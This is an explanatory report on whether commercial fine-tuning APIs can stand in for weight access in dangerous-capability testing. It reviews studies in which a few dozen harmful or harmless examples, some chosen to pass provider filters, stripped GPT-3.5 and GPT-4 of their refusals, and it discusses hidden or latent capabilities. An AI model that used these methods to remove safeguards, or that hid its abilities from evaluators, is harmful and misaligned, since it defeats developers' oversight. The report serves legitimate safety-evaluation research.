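# Commercial fine-tuning APIs as a partial substitute for weight access in testing models for dangerous capabilities

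## What a hosted fine-tuning service lets an outsider do

The text a large language model produces depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. A customer of such a closed model sends in text, called a prompt, and gets text back, but has no direct access to the weights.

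Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of new examples, usually to suit it to one company's task. Anyone with the weights can do this on their own machines. In 2023 OpenAI began offering it as a hosted service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. The customer uploads the examples, OpenAI runs the training, and the customer can then use a private tuned copy but doesn't get its weights.

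Businesses mostly wanted hosted fine-tuning for a house style or a reliable output format. Academics soon found that fine-tuning on a small dataset could also remove a closed model's refusals, so that the tuned copy answered requests the public product turns away. This interested people who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, because few of them ever get the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is only a partial substitute for the weights, and OpenAI is closing its service. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

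### Refusal and inability look alike from outside

Developers put their chat models through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal as a non-informative response to a user's query. The refusal may come from the model's weights, or a separate classifier may detect a sensitive topic and replace the model's answer with a stock reply. An outsider who can only send prompts sees a similar reply in both cases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the basic weaknesses of prompt-only audits, since the auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

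If a closed model refuses a hundred questions about chemical weapons, an evaluator cannot tell from the refusals whether it has the knowledge to answer them. Safety training can make a model refuse whether or not it has that knowledge, so more refusals to similar questions would not show which is true.

Bowen and colleagues showed that how often a model complies with dangerous requests can be a poor guide to its ability. They started from WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that probe knowledge relevant to weapons but look harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. Accuracy on these questions served as a rough measure of ability. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, closer to what a malicious user might type, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge how often each model complied.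 OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied with 10 to 15 per cent of the requests, but on the multiple-choice questions o1 scored 70 to 75 per cent, Claude about 55 and Gemini about 45. GPT-4o's accuracy was in the same range as o1's, but it complied with half of the dangerous requests.

Thirty-nine questions are a small sample, and Bowen and colleagues do not present the figures as a judgment on any of the four models. Harmless-looking multiple-choice questions also test only whether a model picks the right fact out of a list. Testing whether it could guide someone through a long procedure, or write a working attack on a computer system, requires open-ended requests, which safety training blocks.

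The safeguards a developer needs depend on whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it. Users find prompts that get around refusals (jailbreaks), and a thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away. If the model lacks the ability, a failed refusal does little harm, and Bowen and colleagues think that even publishing the weights is likely to be safe. If the model has the ability, they would accept prompt access with suitable restrictions, want highly reliable safeguards in place before the company offers fine-tuning, and rule out handing over the weights. Yet when they surveyed the field in early 2025, they found that outside evaluators had mostly tested versions that refuse. Their examples include the UK's AI Safety Institute and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

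### A fine-tuning job, step by step

When a model refuses to answer, an outsider with access to fine-tuning can train it on new examples as well as rephrase the question. A fine-tuning job starts with a file of these examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the format OpenAI used in 2023, in which each example is a short conversation in three parts. The system message holds standing instructions to the model, of the kind a company writes once for all its users. The user message holds a request, and the target answer is the reply the customer wants the model to give. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 well-made ones.

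The customer uploads the training file and creates a job by naming the base model, the file and a training method. Providers typically screen the data for misuse, and OpenAI also checks the tuned model in 13 safety categories before releasing it to the customer. Training takes minutes or hours; a sample job in the guide took about 15 minutes. The customer then receives an identifier for the tuned model and can send it prompts in the same way as the public model. OpenAI also keeps the versions saved after each of the last three passes through the data, in case the final one has begun to memorise the examples rather than generalise from them. The customer does not receive the weights of either the base model or the tuned one.

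What the provider runs in between is ordinary supervised training. Write sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ for the system message, user message and target answer of example i, and θ for the weights at the start. With m examples in the file, Qi and colleagues give the aim as finding the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the model with the changed weights would produce exactly the target answer after the two messages. The negative natural logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is zero if the target answer is certain, about 0.7 if its probability is one half, and about 6.9 if it is one in a thousand. Because the model writes one fragment at a time, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each given everything before it, and the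 logarithm turns this product into a sum. Training therefore amounts to adjusting the weights in small steps to make each fragment of the target answers more probable given the text before it.

The two messages are to the right of the bar, as conditions, so the model is trained to answer such requests but not to write them. The formula has no term for truth or safety, so training treats a false target answer the same way as a correct one. If the starting model would refuse a request and the target answer complies with it, that answer starts out improbable and its penalty is large. Training reduces the penalty by making compliance more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, fitting the examples in the file also changes its replies to requests outside it. This is how Qi and colleagues, with ten examples, got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

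In the 2023 studies, the customer controlled only the training data and the number of passes over it. The provider chose how far each step moved the weights, how many examples went into a step, and which optimisation method to use. Customers have since gained more control. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, a reference page for developers, lists settings for the step size and the number of examples per step. Besides supervised training, it lists a method that uses preferences between answers and another, reinforcement fine-tuning, that uses a grader's scores of the model's own attempts. The customer can supply the grader, but the provider still determines the training formula.

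### Four levels of access

Companies can also let someone see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse by providing a helpful-only model, a version that the developer makes without training it to refuse. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train for refusal and for other aims at the same time, in which case no earlier, unrestricted version exists and the company has to build one. Developers also use different terms for these models. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models, and Bowen and colleagues could not establish how often that version still refused.

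The table compares the arrangements. Activations, in the last column, are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing a reply. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight, or in the input, would affect a chosen result.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Run test sets; search by hand or by program for prompts that get past refusals | Any change to the model; a separate look at the model and its filters |
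| Hosted fine-tuning | All of the above, and train a private copy on chosen examples and question it | Weights, activations and gradients; the training formula; any data the provider rejects |
| Helpful-only model | Put harmful test requests to a version built not to refuse them | Further training, unless the developer allows it; independent proof of how the developer made it |
| Full weights | Train on any data with any formula; read and alter activations; keep a copy | The developer's training data, code and internal test results, unless it shares them |

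Researchers who classify access disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues call prompt-only access black-box and full access white-box, with grey-box access in between. They say fine-tuning requires at least "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. They mention OpenAI's GPT-3.5 service as an existing interface through which outsiders can reach a model's parameters, and add that auditors would need more flexible ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and reserves white-box for evaluators who can also write their own training formula. Its taxonomy counts access to a helpful-only model as black-box, because the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads replies.

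By that ranking, a commercial fine-tuning customer has deeper access than an evaluator with a helpful-only model. But for the narrower job of getting past refusals, the helpful-only model can easily be more useful. An evaluator with a good one doesn't have to assemble training data, get it past screening, or wonder whether it has damaged the model's abilities along with its refusals. The taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues also ranks *unfiltered* fine-tuning, whereas commercial services normally have filters.

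### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Saying that fine-tuning "brings out" an ability assumes that the model already had it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found no rigorous definition of having a capability, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives an informal one. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs that represent the task. Details such as the wording of the prompt and the format of the reply often affect whether it does. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes any prompt that in effect provides the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single French words into English could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that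 would supply the translations.

Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if some prompt would bring it out but that party does not know the prompt. The usual term for the wider idea is latent capability, which means an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task.

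Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of possessing a capability covers whatever a user could exploit through prompts, but excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that people with fine-tuning access or the weights could therefore exploit. Under this strict definition, a model that fails under every reasonable prompt does not possess the capability, even if it might succeed after a few dozen training examples. That offers little reassurance to a company that sells fine-tuning or fears the theft of its weights.

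The natural fix is to extend the dictionary rule to training data, so that an ability counts as latent if fine-tuning brings it out with examples that do not teach it. A handful of examples showing the model complying with requests on unrelated subjects could hardly teach it chemistry, but several thousand expert answers on the tested subject might. There is no sharp line between these cases, and Greenblatt and colleagues say that after fine-tuning it is not always clear whether a capability was hidden or has been put back in.

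### Why success counts for more than failure

A model's capability on a test can be defined as the highest score it could reach under any fair method of elicitation: any prompt, any set of tools, or any fine-tuning run that does not teach the answers. An evaluator can try only some of these methods and reports the best score. Luck aside, that score is a lower bound on the model's capability, and the true maximum may be much higher. A failed elicitation shows that the methods tried did not work, but it sets no upper bound.

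Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common class of vulnerability, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, left the model's weights unchanged but used different scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The score rose to 71 per cent on a single attempt and to 100 per cent with several, twenty times the first figure.

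Prompting alone is an especially weak way to rule out a dangerous capability. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Fine-tuning avoids some of that search by changing the model itself, but a failed hosted job is still hard to interpret. A low score could mean that the training examples were poor or too few, that the provider rejected the useful ones, that a learning rate the customer couldn't change was wrong for the task, or that the model lacks the ability.

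The lower bound applies only to the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from a standardised question set, and that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. A score of seventy per cent on chemistry questions is firm evidence of how well a model answers such questions, but weaker evidence that it could help with a weapon.

Charnock and colleagues nevertheless write that fine-tuning on custom data gives "a more reliable upper-bound on capability estimates". This makes better sense as a claim about which attackers an evaluator has to outdo than as a claim of proof, which would contradict the argument above. Che and colleagues borrow a rule from engineering that a structure should be tested under more stress than it will meet in use. In their experiments on open-weight models, fine-tuning generally brought out more suppressed knowledge than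 the best prompt-based attacks did. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model competently and still fails to bring out a capability, someone limited to prompts is less likely to succeed. The result is a useful working estimate of what prompt-only attackers can do, but not an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators who were reliably better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities could in principle assess the risk of misuse, and they name fine-tuning as one advantage evaluators might have. Fine-tuning is an advantage only if attackers lack it, but a commercial service sells it to both groups, and an attacker may have more money, better data or more patience than an academic team.

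## Experiments that removed refusals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

By the end of 2023, some outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three groups used this access to test whether a customer could train away a model's refusals, and all three succeeded to some degree. The models are old now, and OpenAI has since changed its checks, but people still cite the groups' papers as proof that fine-tuning undoes safety training, sometimes with the wrong numbers.

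### Ten examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues sorted the uses that OpenAI and Meta forbid into 11 categories and built their test by collecting 30 requests for each, 330 in all. The categories include malware and physical harm, but also adult content, political campaigning and personal financial advice. A high score therefore means that a model breaks its developer's rules, which cover much more than helping with a weapon.

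GPT-4 was given the usage policy, the request and the answer, and scored the answer from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for doing everything the request asked. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5. Untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 1.8 per cent, or six answers out of 330. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the rate to 88.8 per cent. With 100 examples the rate was 91.8 per cent, only 3 percentage points higher.

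The team ran the same experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small chat model whose weights Meta publishes. The table shows harmfulness rates for both models. Its last two rows show the rates before and after tuning on ordinary data.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
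| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Llama-2 still refused more often than GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples, but this doesn't show that it is the safer model. The researchers chose the training settings for Llama-2, while OpenAI chose nearly all of them for GPT-3.5, and different settings could have widened or closed the gap.

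Ten harmful examples might simply have taught the model the kind of answer the test looks for. Qi and colleagues kept the training examples separate from the test requests, but both came partly from the same earlier collection. Another set of ten examples is better evidence that the change was general, because it contained nothing harmful for the models to copy. Tuning on these raised GPT-3.5's rate from 0 to as much as 87.3 per cent and Llama-2's from 0 to 72.1 per cent.

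### Ordinary data weakens refusals too

Most customers who pay for fine-tuning aren't trying to get rid of refusals. To find out what happens to their models, Qi and colleagues tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers with about 50,000 and 14,600 examples. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate went from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent with Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent with Dolly. Llama-2 started near zero and rose by less. (GPT-3.5's starting rate varies because each dataset came with its own system message, which the team also used in the test.)

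The team had first removed the examples that a phrase search marked as related to safety, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a customer who gives safety no thought. The full datasets might have done less damage. When the researchers mixed 500 safety examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request, into the filtered Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's rate was 19.7 per cent instead of 31.8, still well above its initial 5.5 per cent.

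GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell with longer training on Alpaca, from 31.8 per cent after one pass through the data to 27.3 after three and 23.0 after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that a model that overfits the examples also gets worse at answering harmful requests. On Llama-2, where they could vary the training settings, the rate after training on Alpaca ranged from about 16 to 46 per cent, so a careless customer can lose far more of a model's refusals than a careful one.

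Refusals also fell unevenly across categories. In both models and with every ordinary dataset, they fell most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. One possible explanation, according to the team, is that the original safety training covered some categories less thoroughly than others. The average rate is therefore a poor guide for someone testing a single dangerous capability, because a model that answers 30 per cent of all harmful requests may still refuse nearly everything in the relevant category.

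### Why so few examples suffice

Qi and colleagues estimate that developers put thousands or even millions of data points into safety training, yet ten examples undid most of its effect. The researchers concluded that safety training makes only surface-level changes to a model. On Llama-2, where they ran the training themselves, the ten-example job adjusted the weights only five times. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone, removed refusals as well as full training did, at 80.6 per cent against 80.0 with 100 examples. A small change to the model is therefore enough to remove refusals, but it's unclear from these results what the safety training had changed.

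*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" around them. The paper represents a capability as a function f that turns an input into the right answer, and the fine-tuned version as g∘f, which computes f and then applies a small transformation g to the result. If safety training works like this, g turns an answer into a refusal, and further fine-tuning only has to remove g, not teach f again.

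Their evidence comes from small models that they built or trained themselves, so that they would know exactly which abilities each model had. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a model that could count the a's in a string of letters to count b's instead. The fine-tuning strings always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer by counting a's and adding one. A model that had seen very few b-counting tasks before fine-tuning seemed to lose the ability to count a's. But when the fine-tuning had used small updates, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back. A simple classifier could also recover the number of a's from the model's activations, so the model was still computing it. Retraining restored the lost skill in about 3,000 steps, while a model that had never learned to count a's needed 4,500.

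They also ran an experiment closer to ordinary language. They trained models to write short children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. With one fine-tuning method, 12 per cent of the stories contained a twist, the same share as for a control model whose initial training had included no twists. The researchers then trained the models to write twists. After 30 steps, 44 to 56 per cent of the fine-tuned models' stories had one, compared with 31 per cent of the control's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69 to 81 per cent for the fine-tuned models and 44 per cent for the control, which caught up only by step 3,000. The fine-tuning had hidden the ability but left most of it in place.

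Jain and colleagues' study examines what fine-tuning does inside a model more closely than any other evidence here, but its models were very different from GPT-4. They were tiny, and none had learned to refuse anything. The lost skills also came back through training on those same skills, while Jain and colleagues infer that training on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. The Alpaca and Dolly results are consistent with that inference, but also with other explanations.

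*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives an account that deals with refusals directly. The paper calls safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens (fragments of text) of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. One can measure this by comparing the safety-trained model with the base model it came from. At position t in the answer, let pₜ(v) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and qₜ(v) the probability that the base model gives to it. The usual measure of the difference, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

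Dₜ = Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

which is zero if the two models agree completely at that position. In a shallowly trained model, Dₜ is large for the first few tokens and close to zero after that.

Two findings support this account. Merely making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal brought its safety scores close to those of a properly safety-trained model, so a shallow change is enough to pass the usual tests. The 2024 paper also found that safety training mostly changed how models begin their responses. Such a model can look safe in testing but fail if something makes it begin with anything but a refusal.

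This would explain the five training steps. If safety training has barely changed the probabilities of later tokens, a compliant answer is improbable mostly because of its first few tokens, and those tokens account for most of its extra loss in fine-tuning. Every training example then acts on the same small part of the model's behaviour. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but it cites the earlier work for the claim. Its own measurements concern a new defence, which shifts the change made by safety training from the opening refusal to a step in which the model first assesses the request and decides whether to answer.

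However, "shallow" describes the model's output and may not describe its internal states. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined those states partway through an answer, after inserting the markers that normally open the model's turn. A simple classifier could detect harmful content from the states, and the distinction between harmful and harmless content was clearer when the markers were inserted later in the answer. A model's internal states may continue to indicate that its answer is harmful even when nothing in its output does.

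Other researchers treat the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Qi and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2023, along with a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, became easier to attack after tuning on harmless data for mathematics, sentiment labelling and code, and it tries methods designed to prevent forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether the harm comes from the new content or from further training itself. Models tuned on their own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions stayed much safer than models tuned on the answers supplied with the datasets, and one pass over self-written Dolly answers made a model slightly safer. This suggests that the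 harm comes from the new content. The training formula would also lead one to expect this result, since an answer the model would have given anyway carries little penalty and hardly changes the weights.

*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) credits Ji and colleagues (2024) with a proof that language models naturally resist alignment. This would explain the loss of refusals as a return to the model's earlier state.

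These explanations are compatible. Forgetting could well affect the opening tokens first, and a refusal that depends on a few opening tokens is a kind of wrapper. The wrapper account matters most for testing dangerous capabilities because only it implies that the underlying abilities survive, but its direct evidence comes from the models least like commercial ones.

### GPT-4 with 340 examples

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, found that refusals were no harder to remove from GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI offered in 2023, than from GPT-3.5. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training that rewards a model for answers people prefer.) The researchers did the work in a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, which had agreed to let them look for weaknesses.

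Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests with answers from a weaker model, then tested it on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms. One researcher generated the test answers and another labelled them without knowing which model had produced each one. Untuned GPT-4 gave harmful help on 4 of the 59 requests (6.8 per cent) and the tuned version on 56 (94.9 per cent). The four requests that untuned GPT-4 answered were mild: tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails for payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. The researchers thought three of them might not break the terms at all.

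The test used only 59 requests, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around the tuned model's score of 94.9 per cent runs from about 86 to 98 per cent. That still leaves no doubt that the tuning worked. A bigger limitation is that the test requests resembled the training data and did not include the most dangerous kinds. On requests unlike the training data, including ones about weapons, the tuned model still tended to refuse until the team added further prompting.

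The cost of "under $245" is an estimate for the whole process. About $180 of it is for writing the requests, generating the answers and filtering them, much of it student labour at $17 an hour. The remaining $63 is for the tuning itself, at a price the team assumed because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning. They multiplied GPT-3.5's fine-tuning price by 30, the ratio of OpenAI's usage prices for the two models. The same tuning on GPT-3.5 would have cost $2.10.

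### What the "15 examples" did

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, used a larger test, the 520 harmful requests in the public collection AdvBench. They reused the GPT-4 judge and five-point scale from Qi and colleagues. OpenAI's filter rejected the openly harmful datasets they submitted for GPT-4 in this experiment, so their GPT-4 rates come from fine-tuning on harmless-looking data.

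When researchers added a prompting technique to each request, untuned GPT-4 had a harmfulness rate of 0.8 per cent, and GPT-4 tuned on about 11,000 accepted examples had a rate of 80.8 per cent. Without the technique, the tuned model's rate was 3.5 per cent. The tuning left almost all of the model's refusals of plain requests in place but made them easy to get around with the technique.

A smaller dataset weakened the refusals themselves more. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, GPT-4's rate was 71.2 per cent with the technique and 37.3 per cent without it. The 11,000 examples produced a higher rate with the technique, but the 100 examples produced a rate about ten times as high on plain requests. This difference hardly matters to an evaluator who can use both tuning and prompting, but it does matter to a claim that fine-tuning "removed" GPT-4's refusals.

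Pelrine and colleagues also show that ordinary data does not always weaken a model. A thousand Alpaca examples raised GPT-3.5's rate on plain requests from 12.7 to 21.5 per cent but left GPT-4's at zero. With the technique, GPT-4's rate rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent.

The paper's best-known figure comes from its abstract, which says that 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones can be enough to remove GPT-4's main safeguards. The 15 examples were slanted answers about one politician, Hillary Clinton, in a file of more than 2,000 harmless examples. The researchers then asked the tuned model 20 questions about her and had untuned GPT-4 rate the tone of the answers. Negative answers rose from one (5 per cent) to six (30 per cent), and with 30 slanted examples all 20 were negative. This is good evidence that a small part of a dataset can bias a model on one subject, which could happen by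 accident if a company trains on conversations with its users. It is not evidence that 15 examples remove GPT-4's refusals in general, although the abstract gives readers good reason to take it as a stronger version of Zhan and colleagues' result with 340 examples.

### Later models

All three studies came out before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so they do not show whether refusals can be removed as easily from later hosted models. More recent papers repeat the finding but do not always retest it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) states that tuning on 100 harmless samples can severely degrade a model's safety, citing earlier work, some of it from 2023. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) gives the ten-example result as a success rate of over 90 per cent, but Qi and colleagues measured 88.8 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 50.0 per cent on Llama-2.

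*Unforgotten Safety* and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* report newer experiments on Llama and Mistral models. Their results make it unlikely that the weakness was limited to OpenAI's 2023 models. They don't give a rate for any later hosted model, which may have better safety training and whose provider may reject the fine-tuning data.

### Rates from different papers do not compare

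The rates above are not directly comparable between papers. Before any fine-tuning, for example, GPT-3.5 has a harmfulness rate of 1.8 per cent in Qi and colleagues' main test and 63.7 per cent in Pelrine and colleagues' main test, while Zhan and colleagues report 6.8 per cent.

Much of the gap between 1.8 and 63.7 per cent comes from the added prompting technique, without which Pelrine and colleagues' figure drops to 12.7 per cent. The choice of requests also differs, but that can't explain all of the remaining gap, because Qi and colleagues ran untuned GPT-3.5 on the same 520 AdvBench requests and got 0.4 per cent. For that run they used a simpler judge, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrases. The standing instructions may also have differed.

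Different judges can give very different results for the same answers. For GPT-3.5 after ten harmful examples, the GPT-4 judge put the rate of harmful answers at 88.8 per cent and the phrase search put it at 77.0, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3 per cent. After Alpaca tuning, the phrase search gave a higher rate than the GPT-4 judge, 44.6 per cent against 31.8. The phrase search both misses harmful answers and flags harmless ones. In one case, the model was asked for a forum post to lure gamblers into risky bets and instead wrote one about responsible gambling. The phrase search counted this as harmful because the model had not apologised or declined.

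The GPT-4 judge also has limits. Four members of Qi and colleagues' team scored 400 answers by hand to check it. On the five-point scale, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). When they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with the cutoff at a score of 3, kappa rose to 0.79. But the harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5, so it depends on the finer distinctions, where agreement was lower. Zhan and colleagues used a looser criterion that also counted answers that helped the user while advising against the act.

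Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, can also affect harmfulness scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that higher temperatures made Llama-based models score as more harmful but made no visible difference to Mistral-based ones. Qi and colleagues had set the temperature to zero.

Which of two models appears more harmful can depend on the test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 scored as more harmful than Llama-2 when GPT-4 judged the responses to Qi and colleagues' own requests, at 91.8 per cent against 80.0. Llama-2 scored as more harmful on AdvBench with the phrase search, at 95.6 per cent against 85.0.

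The difference between before and after within one study is reliable because the requests, judge and prompting stay fixed. Pelrine and colleagues partially replicated the ten-example result in this way. They tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples of their own, and its rate on plain requests rose from 12.7 to 59.4 per cent. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the original rise from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Each row below is best read on its own, from left to right.

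| Study and model | Training data | Cost | Test requests | Judge, and what counts | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | Under $0.20, tuning fee only | 330 in 11 categories | GPT-4; top score only | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | Not reported | Same 330 | Same | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 50,000 everyday instructions (Alpaca) | Not reported | Same 330 | Same | 5.5% → 31.8% |
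| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 14,600 everyday instructions (Dolly) | Not reported | Same 330 | Same | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | Under $245, estimated, with labour | 59 | Human; full or partial help | 6.8% → 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4 | 100 harmless examples | Not reported | 520 (AdvBench) | GPT-4; top score only | 0.8% → 71.2% with added prompting; 0% → 37.3% without |
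| Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 11,000 accepted examples | Not reported | Same 520 | Same | 0.8% → 80.8% with added prompting; 0% → 3.5% without |

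## What a tuned model's scores say about its abilities

Fine-tuning took GPT-3.5 from answering almost no harmful requests to answering most of them. The tuned model has largely stopped refusing, but its answers may not be any good. To find out whether a closed model could help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to measure both how often it refuses and how good its answers are.

### Willingness and competence

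Suppose an evaluator has a test with an answer key and counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The score is then a product:

score = share of questions answered × share correct among the answers

The share of questions the model answers measures its willingness, meaning only how often it doesn't refuse. The share of those answers that are correct measures its competence. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, since a model gives useful information only when it is both willing and able to.

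Take an invented test of 200 questions on hazardous subjects, with these results before and after fine-tuning:

| | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 (5%) | 180 (90%) |
| Correct answers | 6 | 108 |
| Share correct among the answers | 60% | 60% |
| Score | 3% | 54% |

The score rises eighteenfold, while the share of answers that are correct stays at 60 per cent. On these figures, the whole gain comes from the model answering more questions. The rise therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model eighteen times as knowledgeable, nor does the original score of 3 per cent measure what the model knew before tuning.

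The 60 per cent score is less certain for the original model than for the tuned one, because the original answered only ten questions. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent for the original model and from about 53 to 67 per cent for the tuned one. The ten questions are probably also unrepresentative, because a safety-trained model is likely to answer the mildest ones. The tuned model gives the evaluator a far larger and more varied sample.

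The tuned model still refuses 20 of the 200 questions. Without refusals, it would score between 54 per cent, if it got all 20 wrong, and 64 per cent, if it got them all right. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but it applies only to this tuned copy, tested in this way. The original model might be capable of more than 64 per cent, because tuning may have reduced its accuracy and a better prompt or better tools might have raised it. The original's own results don't set a useful upper limit either, because it refused 190 questions and its score without refusals could be anywhere from 3 to 98 per cent.

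Guessing can also raise a score. If each question has four options, a model that answers 180 of the 200 at random will get about 45 right, a score of 22.5 per cent. Removing refusals can therefore lift a score well above zero without revealing any knowledge. A rough correction assumes that the model has the knowledge to answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. For a score of 60 per cent, k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.60, so k is about 0.47. This is only an approximation, because real models often have enough partial knowledge to rule out an option or two.

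### Did fine-tuning damage GPT-4?

An evaluator can measure a model's competence separately from its refusals by testing it on subjects it hardly ever refuses, because it answers close to 100 per cent of those questions both before and after tuning. Zhan and colleagues did this with the GPT-4 they had tuned on 340 harmful examples, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4, before → after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after |
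|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 0.820 → 0.813 | 0.690 → 0.687 |
| AGIEval | Questions from exams for people | 0.533 → 0.514 | 0.392 → 0.397 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 0.37 → 0.35 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.851 → 0.821 | 0.549 → 0.552 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 0.7 to 3 percentage points lower on each of the four benchmarks, a drop of 1 to 5 per cent from its starting score. Zhan and colleagues conclude that removing refusals does not make the model less useful. The scores suggest that it became slightly less useful, although they give no margins of error and some of the drop may be noise.

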